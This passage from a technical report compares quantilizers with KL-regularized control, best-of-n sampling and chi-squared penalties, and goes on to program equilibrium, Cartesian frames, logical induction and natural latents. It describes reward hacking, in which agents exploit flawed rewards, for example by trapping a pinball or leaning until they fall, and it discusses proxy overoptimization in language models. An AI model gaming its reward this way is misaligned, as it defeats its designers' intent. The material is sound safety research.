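Another worry is that a machine told to find a good enough option might build a maximizer to find one. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do, but this protection, like the rest of the guarantee, depends on the quality of the base distribution.

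### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL divergence of a policy P from the base distribution D is

KL = Σ P(*a*) ln(P(*a*)/D(*a*)).

Todorov interpreted the KL divergence as the average amount a controller pays a system to behave differently from how it would if left alone. For each outcome that occurs, the controller pays the logarithm of how many times more likely it has made that outcome. If it doubles an outcome's probability, it pays ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, whenever that outcome happens. If it has made the outcome less likely, it receives a payment instead.

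KL-regularized control maximizes the expected reward minus β times this average price:

Σ P(*a*)*r*(*a*) − β Σ P(*a*) ln(P(*a*)/D(*a*)).

The solution takes only a few lines, which *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* sets out on the basis of Todorov's work. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the expression into

−β Σ P(*a*) ln[P(*a*) / (D(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β))].

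The numbers D(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

P*(*a*) = D(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / Z.

The objective is then β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of P from P*. The first term doesn't depend on P. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if P equals P*. The best policy is therefore P*, the base distribution with each action reweighted by exp(reward/β).

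In the vineyard, a machine that uses this rule with β = 5 does worse than the quantilizer.

| Policy | Chance of draining the well | Average crop value | Expected hidden harm | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growers | 0.1% | 75.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 90.1 | 10 | 2.3 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 4.7% | 86.5 | 47 | 1.1 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 6.9 |

The KL-regularized machine stays closer to the growers as measured by KL divergence, but it drains the well nearly five times as often as the quantilizer. Doubling β lowers the chance of draining the well to 0.9%, but it also lowers the average crop value to 80.8. By the optimality theorem, no policy that caps each action at ten times its base probability can achieve a higher average crop value than the quantilizer's 90.1.

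### From control theory to language models

Control theorists adopted this kind of penalty because it made problems easier to solve. In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), Kappen found a class of control problems in which a difficult nonlinear equation becomes linear. One can then simulate a noisy process forwards and estimate the solution from samples, instead of working backwards from the end of the task.

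Todorov did something similar for systems that move between a finite number of states. In the usual formulation, one has to search for the best control in every state. Todorov let the controller choose the probabilities of the next state directly. As Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, explain, a controller with that much freedom would simply go to the cheapest state. The KL penalty rules out this trivial answer, and the best control then follows from the formula above without any search. If *v*(*i*) is the lowest expected cost from state *i* onwards, setting *z*(*i*) = exp(−*v*(*i*)) gives

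*z*(*i*) = exp(−cost of *i*) × Σ *p*(*i*→*j*) *z*(*j*),

where *p*(*i*→*j*) is the probability that the uncontrolled system moves from *i* to *j*. A computer can solve this by starting with a guess for *z* and applying the equation repeatedly. Todorov used the method to approximate shortest paths through a network, and to build a learning algorithm that converged faster than a standard one on larger mazes. He took the costs as given and never asked what would happen if they were wrong.

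Jaques and colleagues (2017) brought the penalty to neural networks in *Sequence Tutor: Conservative Fine-Tuning of Sequence Generation Models with KL-control*, whose title names the older field, KL-control. They took a network that had learned to write melodies from real music and used rewards based on rules of music theory to improve its melodies. The penalty kept the network from forgetting what it had already learned.

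Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, crediting it to Jaques and colleagues. A second model, trained on people's choices of the best of four responses, scored each new response. The language model's reward was this score minus β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the response had become since fine-tuning began. One of their reasons for this penalty was to keep the model within the range where the scores were valid.

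That last reason is close to Taylor's. By 2019, some researchers were using the penalty to protect against a faulty reward, although they had inherited the penalty from people who wanted equations they could solve. It is less clear how much protection it gave them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained models against an imperfect scorer and judged the results with a better one. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

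Developers disagreed about the penalty in 2025, particularly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. DeepSeek kept it when training its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *DAPO* (2025), an open method for the same kind of training, left it out on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. In its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 later that year, DeepSeek recommended varying the penalty's strength by subject and said a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

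Without the KL penalty, the main restraint is often a rule that discourages large changes in any single update. Many methods remove the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update. This resembles a quantilizer's cap on ratios, but the baseline for the ratio changes with every update. A hundred updates that each raised a very rare action's probability by 20% would make it about 80 million times as likely as at the start.

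### Limits on the average and on the maximum

Todorov's control cost is the average log ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy. A KL limit restricts this average, whereas a quantilizer restricts the largest log ratio. Both measures are Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter called the order. Higher orders give more weight to actions whose probability has risen sharply. On the usual scale, KL divergence has order 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio is the limit as the order goes to infinity. The chi-squared divergence, which corresponds to order 2, is the average ratio under the new policy, minus 1.

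A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes every action it keeps 100 times as likely, apart from any action on the cut-off. Its average and highest price are therefore the same, ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is 99. But another policy with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats can spread its payments very differently. Suppose some event has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, and the policy raises it to *p* while leaving everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is almost exactly

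*p* ln(*p*/10⁻⁶) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which reaches 4.6 when *p* is about 0.38. The controller pays a high price when the event happens, but it pays it only 38% of the time and collects a little on the other occasions.

| Limit, set at the value for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 1% |
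| Largest ratio of 100 | 0.01% |

A KL-regularized policy makes the event that likely only if the reward is high enough. If all rewards lie within a range R, no probability ratio can exceed exp(R/β). This cap can still be very weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it is about 22,000.

Some other mixtures of imitation and reward put no cap on hidden loss. Carey points out that if an agent deterministically picks one action from a continuous range, that action had zero probability under the base distribution, and the hidden loss from it could be of any size, even if the agent gave some weight to imitation when it chose. The KL-regularized optimum avoids this particular failure because it still samples its actions at random.

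Dvijotham and Todorov extended KL control to the Rényi divergences three years before Taylor introduced the quantilizer, but they didn't arrive at her rule. They changed the controller's risk sensitivity along with the divergence to keep the equations linear. Whatever the order of the divergence, their optimal policy reweights the base distribution by an exponential and never truncates it as a quantilizer does.

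They also described their risk-averse controllers as players in a game against an adversary. The adversary alters the system's next state but is penalized for deviating from the controller's choice, and both players know the true costs. A quantilizer, by contrast, is the best response to an adversary who chooses hidden costs after seeing the policy. It therefore optimizes for the worst case, as maxmin expected utility does, but over possible utility functions.

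### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, draws *n* responses from the base distribution and uses the one with the highest score. Language model developers often use it because it requires no further training. A response can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most *n* times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same guarantee against hidden harms as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

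Its KL divergence is smaller. If no two actions have the same score, it is almost exactly

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

or 3.6 nats for *n* = 100, compared with 4.6 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer gets somewhat more utility for the same cap, as the optimality theorem requires. An action drawn from the top 1% ranks on average above 99.5% of the base distribution, while the best of 100 draws ranks on average above 99.0%.

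The two methods are also closely related as procedures. To approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01, one can draw 10,000 actions and pick one at random from the best 100. With only 100 draws, the best 1% is a single action, so this becomes best-of-100. Neither is practical if q is very small, because finding an action in the top billionth takes around a billion draws. A machine would then have to search for good actions directly, which makes it harder to be sure that it finds them in the right proportions.

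Best-of-*n* is therefore the closest thing to a quantilizer in common use. People use it because it is easy, and the cap on ratios is a side effect.

### When rare errors are very large

The difference between limiting the average and limiting the maximum is greatest when the error in the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than exponentially as *x* grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that with such errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but their true value is no better than the base distribution's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

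An example shows how. Suppose the chance that the score overstates an action by more than *x* is 1/*x*², for *x* of at least 1. Errors above a million then have a base probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this to one in a thousand gains at least

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

in measured reward, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. The other 99.9% of the time, it does what the base distribution would have done. A policy that goes further into the tail, but does so less often, can have a larger gain and a smaller divergence, because the price of each rare action grows only with the logarithm of *x*.

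The formula for the KL-regularized optimum shows the same failure. With a heavy tail, exp(*r*/β) grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β and there is no best policy. An actual training run would still end at some policy, but the KL penalty wouldn't determine which one.

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can work well if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value, with the true value rising as β falls. They searched for inputs that several open reward models scored very highly, and the results looked consistent with light tails. So they identified a way KL penalties can fail, but did not show that it was the main problem with the models of 2024. Future rewards might come from sources with heavier tails, such as money.

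A quantilizer does better in the example, but it isn't a complete solution. The average error is 2 under the base distribution, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would average only 20 even if it chose purely by error. The cap keeps the damage finite, but the top 1% of actions by score might still be mostly actions with large errors, and their true value could be no higher than average.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

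In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assumed that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward under the base distribution, rather than assuming a hidden cost. A proxy is a reward that stands in for the true one, as the crop value did in the vineyard. They counted it as reward hacking if optimizing the proxy then lowers the true reward.

Their main bound is easy to derive. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base distribution, and let ρ be their correlation, which is positive. The proxy is then

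ρ × (true reward) + √(1 − ρ²) × (error),

where the error is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy whose chi-squared divergence is χ² can raise the average of such an error by at most √χ². It follows that

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ.

For example, a policy might raise the proxy by 2 standard deviations when the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.8. If χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 99, the bound is negative, so the true reward might have fallen.

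No such bound is possible with KL divergence, because in the earlier example a tiny KL divergence can make the average error arbitrarily large. The example still works with a slightly lighter tail, such as 1/*x*³, which gives the errors the finite standard deviation that the bound requires. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommended a chi-squared penalty. They also applied it to how often a policy visits each situation, because a small early change in behaviour can lead to quite new situations. In four settings, including the fine-tuning of a language model, this prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions.

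Their result supports Taylor's concern about large ratios but doesn't favour her particular rule. A chi-squared penalty is less strict than a quantilizer, but it requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward to begin with. A quantilizer's guarantee requires only that the expected hidden cost be low under the base distribution.

### Experiments with quantilizers

Few people have tested quantilizers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave one of the first extensions, for an agent that sometimes receives a false reward signal. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks at random from those where it observed a high reward, and stays there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold for a high reward is 1 minus the square root of the share of corrupt states, so it is 0.9 if 1% of the states give false rewards. Under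 certain assumptions, the agent loses little on average when corrupt states are rare, because most of the states where it observed a high reward do have a high true reward.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the machine's reward differed from what the designer wanted. A car in a valley had to reach a finish line, but its reward measured how far right it was. A one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its reward measured how far it leaned. In a pinball game, the reward was the score, but the designer didn't want the machine to score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and leaving it bouncing there.

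Carey trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on these rewards, and all three exploited them. The car sat on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. To build the quantilizers, he ranked recordings of human play by the faulty reward and trained a network to imitate the top-ranked ones. He and a volunteer played thousands of rounds to make the recordings for the car and the robot.

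The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks by the designer's standard. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping robot task clearly beat a network that imitated all of the human play. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network. The theory offered a guarantee only for the pinball game, because it was the only task where the hidden part could only lower the score.

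The results are old and small, and they don't show whether quantilizers are safer than a KL penalty, because they compare quantilizers only with pure imitation and pure optimization. An imitating network also only approximates a quantilizer, and the guarantee doesn't cover approximation errors. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

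### Whether the two ideas match

Quantilizers and KL-regularized control match only partly. Both seek reward while limiting how far the policy moves from a base distribution, and they measure that movement with divergences from the same family. But the two limits produce different policies, neither of which is a special case of the other. The methods also address different problems, since Todorov used KL-regularized control for speed and Taylor proposed quantilizers for safety.

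Control theory's penalty does have a guarantee against hidden costs, though a weaker one. For any hidden cost *c* and any positive number *s*, a standard inequality gives

expected *c* under P ≤ *s* × [KL + ln(average of exp(*c*/*s*) under D)].

This bound is useful if very large harms are extremely rare under the base distribution, because the exponential magnifies them. In the vineyard, the KL-regularized machine with β = 5 has a divergence of about 1.15 nats, and the best choice of *s* limits its expected harm to about 247. The quantilizer's limit is 10, even though its KL divergence is twice as large.

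Ortega and Lee (2014) had already interpreted the KL penalty as protection against an adversary, in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Their imaginary adversary imposes costs on the agent but incurs an exponential penalty for doing so. The older tradition therefore had worst-case reasoning about costs a year before Taylor's paper. Taylor added two results that control theory had not offered. One is a guarantee that depends only on the average hidden cost, however unevenly that cost is spread, and the other is a proof that her rule achieves the most utility possible under that guarantee.

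A result in finance is closer to the optimality theorem. Expected shortfall is the average loss in, for example, the worst 1% of cases. By the early 2000s, mathematicians studying financial risk knew that this average equals the highest expected loss under any distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as it originally was. If we replace losses with utilities and market outcomes with actions, the maximizing distribution is a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Risk analysts used the result to measure how bad losses could get. Taylor applied the same mathematics to the new problem of choosing actions, whether or not she knew of the earlier result.

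The widespread use of KL penalties in language models doesn't add independent support for either idea, because Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who took it from control theory. A better candidate for independent discovery comes from Carey, who says that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch rediscovered quantilization on their own in 2017, while working on machines that plan with a learned model of the world. A planner that maximizes over such a model tends to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong, which is Taylor's problem in another setting. Mishra and colleagues didn't analyse in much detail why their method worked, and Carey doesn't say how he knows that they hadn't seen Taylor's paper.

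## Four further cases: program equilibrium, Chu spaces, forecasting and common information

People cite quantilizers, infra-Bayesianism and functional decision theory in this dispute largely because someone had noticed that they resemble older work, so these three cases can't show what is typical of agent foundations. Four more concepts from the field give a slightly wider view, though three of them have the same selection problem. The fourth, logical induction, is a better check because it is among the field's best-known results and nobody seems to have proposed a single older theory as its equivalent.

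### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Suppose two people play a prisoner's dilemma through computer programs. Each program receives the other's source code, then chooses whether to keep, which adds 1 to its owner's winnings, or give, which adds 3 to the other owner's. Each owner gets 3 if both programs give and 1 if both keep.

The economist R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that makes cooperation stable here. The program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. An owner who faces it does best by submitting the same program, because it defects against any other, whose owner then earns at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz described it again in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither owner could do better by switching.

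*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and explains that it is fragile because it defects against anything that isn't a perfect copy. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), gave the example of an extra space in one program. He also imagined one owner writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other. A list of approved programs helps only with programs that somebody thought of in advance. Running the other program to see what it does also fails, because two programs that each run the other never finish.

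Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as those axioms prove only truths, no program can exploit FairBot.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Both might cooperate, but it seems just as consistent that neither finds a proof and both defect. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for the statement that φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that if Peano arithmetic proves

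□φ → φ,

then it proves φ.

The theorem is surprising because "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" sounds harmless for any φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ. If ψ has a proof, then so does □ψ → φ. A computer can check the proof of ψ, so □ψ has a proof too, and the two together prove φ. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Combined with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So Peano arithmetic proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ and φ.

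Now take two FairBots that different people wrote. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From the way the programs work,

□B → A and □A → B.

Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part, so

□(A and B) → (A and B).

Löb's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself. The argument doesn't depend on how either programmer wrote the code. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

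A real program can't search for proofs forever, but one that searches only up to a fixed proof length still cooperates with programs of the same kind if that length is large enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) developed the logic for such programs. Andrew Critch published a version in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, so outside referees have reviewed this part of the field.

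FairBot also bears on Campbell's objection to Gauthier, because two FairBots' choices depend on each other in the same way as two constrained maximizers' choices, and Löb's theorem settles what the FairBots do. Like a constrained maximizer, FairBot cooperates with a partner who would cooperate with anyone, so with the payoffs above it gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it finds a second proof, which shows that the other program would defect against one that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it, as an FDT agent would. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. The search for the second proof has to use axioms stronger than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against a constant defector only because there is no proof that the defector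 cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, since that would amount to proving its own consistency.

Members of the forum LessWrong had worked out the identity-checking program before they knew of the older papers. In 2012 the post *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”* reported that its author had come across Tennenholtz's work by accident. He and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who later co-wrote the FairBot paper, had each searched the literature and missed it because they used the wrong keywords. The author then found a related paper while looking, as he remembered it, for work on decisions with limited computing time. The episode gave him "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

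This is better evidence of independence than any of the three main pairs offers, because the people involved recorded their failed searches at the time. Academics also repeated the discovery, and Oesterheld thinks researchers reinvented the setting about three times after 1984. But the program they kept finding is close to the first thing anyone would try, so its recurrence is a little like that of the trapezoidal rule. Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that rational players should cooperate because they reason alike, may also be a common source, though Oesterheld doesn't know whether it influenced the earliest papers.

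The forum's members duplicated some earlier work because they didn't know about it, but they corrected the mistake before they published. Barasz and colleagues cite Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz and credit them with CliqueBot. Cooperation by proof seems to have been new, and other researchers now use it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the FairBot argument in an appendix. Oesterheld also made simulation work with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that such a program and FairBot cooperate with each other.

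### Cartesian frames and Chu spaces

Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wanted to describe agents without assuming where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. His Cartesian frames are one way to draw that line. A frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of acts, a set E of environment states, and a function that assigns a world in W to each act-state pair. The grape grower's decision is a small example, with her utilities standing for the worlds.

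| | Dry week | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Pick today | 70 | 70 |
| Wait | 100 | 20 |

A Chu space over a set K consists of a set of points, a set of states, and a function that assigns an element of K to each pair of a point and a state. Po-Hsiang Chu had described the general construction in 1979. The two definitions differ only in the names of their parts.

Two theories can share their objects and still differ in how they relate one object to another, so the comparison has to cover the maps as well. Suppose the grower can now also sell her crop on the vine for 60 whatever the weather. This adds a row to the table. A map from the old frame to the new one consists of a function *g* from old acts to new acts and a function *h* from new states back to old states. For every old act *a* and new state *f*, it must satisfy

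outcome of *a* in *h*(*f*) = outcome of *g*(*a*) in *f*.

Sending each act and each kind of weather to the one with the same name in the other frame satisfies this condition. No map goes from the new frame to the old one, because nothing in the old frame yields 60. The direction of the map therefore shows that the grower has gained an option. Maps between Chu spaces obey the same condition, so the frames match Chu spaces completely.

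*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* states that the frames "are exactly Chu spaces" and explains that Garrabrant renamed them because he interprets them in terms of agency, which also draws attention to different mathematical questions. This is the clearest and most openly declared example of renaming in this report. It is unclear whether he knew of Chu spaces when he first wrote his definition. His slides for a talk, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), list the theory's "conceptual parents" as Marcus Hutter's model of an agent, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory.

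Recognizing the match gave him existing mathematics he could use. For example, one can swap the agent and the environment by turning the table on its side. One can also combine two frames into a sum, where the agent may take an act from either frame, or a product, where the agent chooses an act for each and the environment determines which counts. Standard results on Chu spaces imply that swapping the two sides turns a sum into a product. They also relate these operations to linear logic, in which using a premise consumes it. Pratt had already set out much of this in his lectures, *Chu Spaces* (1999).

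The match is poor evidence that Garrabrant's account of agency is natural, because many kinds of mathematical structure can be represented as Chu spaces. Pratt's notes represent ordered sets, topological spaces and vector spaces this way, and include a chapter on several senses in which Chu spaces are universal objects of mathematics. A new concept therefore has a good chance of being a Chu space whether or not it is natural, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. Decision theorists had also been drawing tables of acts and states for decades.

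The value of what Garrabrant added depends on its uses. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) presented the theory to philosophers as a way to say exactly when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a company. The same definition covers commitment, since someone who has bound herself by a promise counts as a subagent of the person she was before. They also use maps to move between coarse and detailed descriptions of a decision. They hope this will help with an old problem of Leonard Savage's, whether the best act in a simplified decision is still best once the details are filled in. The paper provides a vocabulary for that question but does not answer it.

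### Logical induction and earlier theories of betting

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, in the logician's sense that the first can't be true while the second is false. A coherent reasoner never gives a statement less probability than something that implies it, so she must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even though 10% would be a sensible estimate for someone who hasn't computed it.

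*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats such probabilities as prices. Every sentence has a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. Each day, a reasoner sets the prices at which traders can buy and sell these shares, while a slow deductive process announces theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, judged by what the theorems so far leave open. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices with a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time (roughly, without the work growing explosively).

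If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.5 for later and later digits, a trader could sell a share in each. It would receive 0.5 per share and pay out 1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 0.4. By keeping its stakes small until earlier bets had paid off, the trader could limit its risk while its total gain grew without bound. The price must therefore approach 0.1, unless there is some quick way to predict the digits.

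Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can calculate such prices, though far too slowly for practical use. The main step is to find prices at which the traders, taken together, have nothing to gain. Suppose one trader wants to buy 0.6 − *p* shares in a sentence at price *p*, and another wants to buy 2(0.3 − *p*), where a negative number means selling. Their combined demand is 1.2 − 3*p*, which is zero at a price of 0.4. The first then buys 0.2 shares from the second, so whatever one wins the other loses. The algorithm gradually adds more traders.

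Much of this has precedents. Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weakening of the argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti that incoherent probabilities expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees her an overall loss. In 1967, Ian Hacking had called for a weaker version for limited reasoners. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their results as extending a learning algorithm by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock that used betting markets.

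Their survey of related work omits two closer precedents. In *Probability and Finance* (2001), Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt probability theory on betting games, following an idea that Jean Ville had published in 1939. In their framework, a law of probability holds if a bettor who risks only a starting stake has a strategy that would make the bettor infinitely rich whenever the law failed. Logical induction uses the same standard of limited risk and unlimited gain. In 2005 Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer showed that a forecaster can keep any single betting strategy from making money, provided its stakes vary continuously with her forecast. If the strategy buys at some forecasts and sells at others, it does neither at some forecast in between. If it always buys, she can announce 1, and if it always sells, she can announce 0. Logical induction applies the same argument to many sentences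 at once.

The other related idea is calibrated forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance, and likewise for other numbers. An adversary who controls the weather can make any forecaster who follows a fixed rule miscalibrated, by making it rain exactly when her forecast is below 50%. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated against any adversary by choosing her forecasts partly at random.

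For a logical inductor, this adversary is a sentence stating that its own price today is below 0.5. The inductor relies on continuity instead of randomizing. Traders' bets must, by definition, vary continuously with the price, so no trader can bet heavily just below 0.5 and not at all just above it. The prices of such sentences approach 0.5, and no trader can profit from the remaining error. Vovk and his co-authors had also used continuity in place of randomness.

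The results about logic have no such precedent in the work of Foster and Vohra or Shafer and Vovk. In the older forecasting games, the forecaster soon learns whether it rained. A logical inductor must assign probabilities to sentences that may not be settled for a very long time, or ever, and whose truth already follows from its axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it learns many patterns long before it could verify them case by case, and that it comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

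So logical induction has no complete match. Describing it loosely as "beliefs are betting odds" would match it to much of the history of probability, which is the danger of looking for resemblances afterwards. It is unclear whether any of the closer precedents influenced Garrabrant and colleagues indirectly, perhaps through the literature on prediction markets. If they hadn't read Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, they may have spent time on a step they could have borrowed.

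Garrabrant and colleagues' best argument for the concept doesn't depend on a match with older work. They listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, many of them for decades. They designed the algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten others turned out to follow. This is some evidence that the criterion is natural, just as Turing's definition of computability gained support because so much else agreed with it. But they drew up the list themselves, and they admit that the algorithm has some of the properties only in the limit, with no useful guarantee of how soon.

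### Natural latents and common information

Two people can make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different hidden variables, which statisticians call latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one person can be sure that her latent is a function of the other's, so that a translation between them exists. They consider two observations, X₁ and X₂, and two conditions on a latent Λ:

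- mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows Λ
- redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is natural. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. Measuring either of two distant portions of the gas is enough to find the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about the other.

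Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's only mediates between the observations X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent must then determine anything the two observations have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because each observation determines it. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent must be a function of any mediating latent Bob chooses. He can choose X₁ or X₂, since each mediates trivially, so Alice's latent must be a function of each observation alone, which is redundancy.

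Information theorists had studied the two conditions separately in the 1970s, as *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much two observers can extract that is certain to agree. Their common information is the entropy, or average information content, of the largest variable that each observer can compute alone. In 1975 Aaron Wyner asked how much it takes to explain a correlation completely. His measure, in the notation of dit's *Wyner Common Information*, a page from the manual of a software library, reduces for two variables to

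min I(X₁, X₂ : V),

where V ranges over the variables that make X₁ and X₂ independent, and I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Gács and Körner's measure thus concerns redundancy, and Wyner's concerns mediation.

Suppose two growers at opposite ends of a valley each record whether there was frost overnight. Each records frost on half the nights, and they disagree on one night in ten.

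| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Gács and Körner's common information | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.53 |
| Wyner's common information | 0.87 |

The first figure is zero because every combination of notes sometimes occurs. If each grower computes an answer from their own notes and the two answers must always match, the first grower's answer for "frost" has to equal the second's for both "frost" and "no frost". By the same reasoning, all the answers have to be the same. The third figure assumes that the valley has a true condition, which each grower independently gets wrong 5.3% of the time. This produces exactly the right rate of disagreement, and Wyner proved that no simpler explanation does.

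Gács and Körner's measure is at most the mutual information, which is at most Wyner's measure. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal, which happens here if the growers' notes always agree. A little noise breaks the equality. If the second grower copies the first but writes down a coin toss instead on 1% of nights, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, while Gács and Körner's measure falls from 1 bit to 0.

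Wentworth and Lorell knew that the interesting cases are approximate, and proved their theorems with room for error. In the valley, the true condition mediates perfectly, but a grower who has seen only her own note is still missing about 0.30 bits of it. What they hadn't worked out was how small the two errors can be together. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* used the older theory to answer this for some cases. It measures redundancy slightly differently, by how much each observation would add about the latent to someone who already has the other. The two amounts then add up to

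I(X₁, X₂ : Λ) − I(X₁ : X₂) + (mediation error).

For the frost this is 0.87 − 0.53 + 0 = 0.34 bits, or 0.17 for each grower. For two measurements with a bell-shaped joint distribution and correlation ρ, a latent that mediates perfectly must leave at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits on average. This minimum approaches half a bit as the measurements become identical, but drops to zero when they are exactly the same. The post derived the whole trade-off between the two errors from a result in information theory that Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar had already published.

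Wentworth and Lorell's paper has five references, none of them to Gács and Körner or to Wyner. This suggests they reached the two conditions independently, though such a short list doesn't prove it. They could have encountered common information even if they read only about machine learning, because *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, by Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, had adapted it for neural networks. The match is also more specific than most, since the exact case of the new concept is the case where two older measures coincide. Still, independence and determination are among the first tools anyone trained in probability would use on this problem, so shared training explains part of the match.

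The older theory includes neither the question about translation nor the proof that only natural latents guarantee it. But anyone who had started from Wyner's work would already have known that exact natural latents almost never exist, and would have had the tools to calculate how close to exact a latent can get.

### The four cases compared

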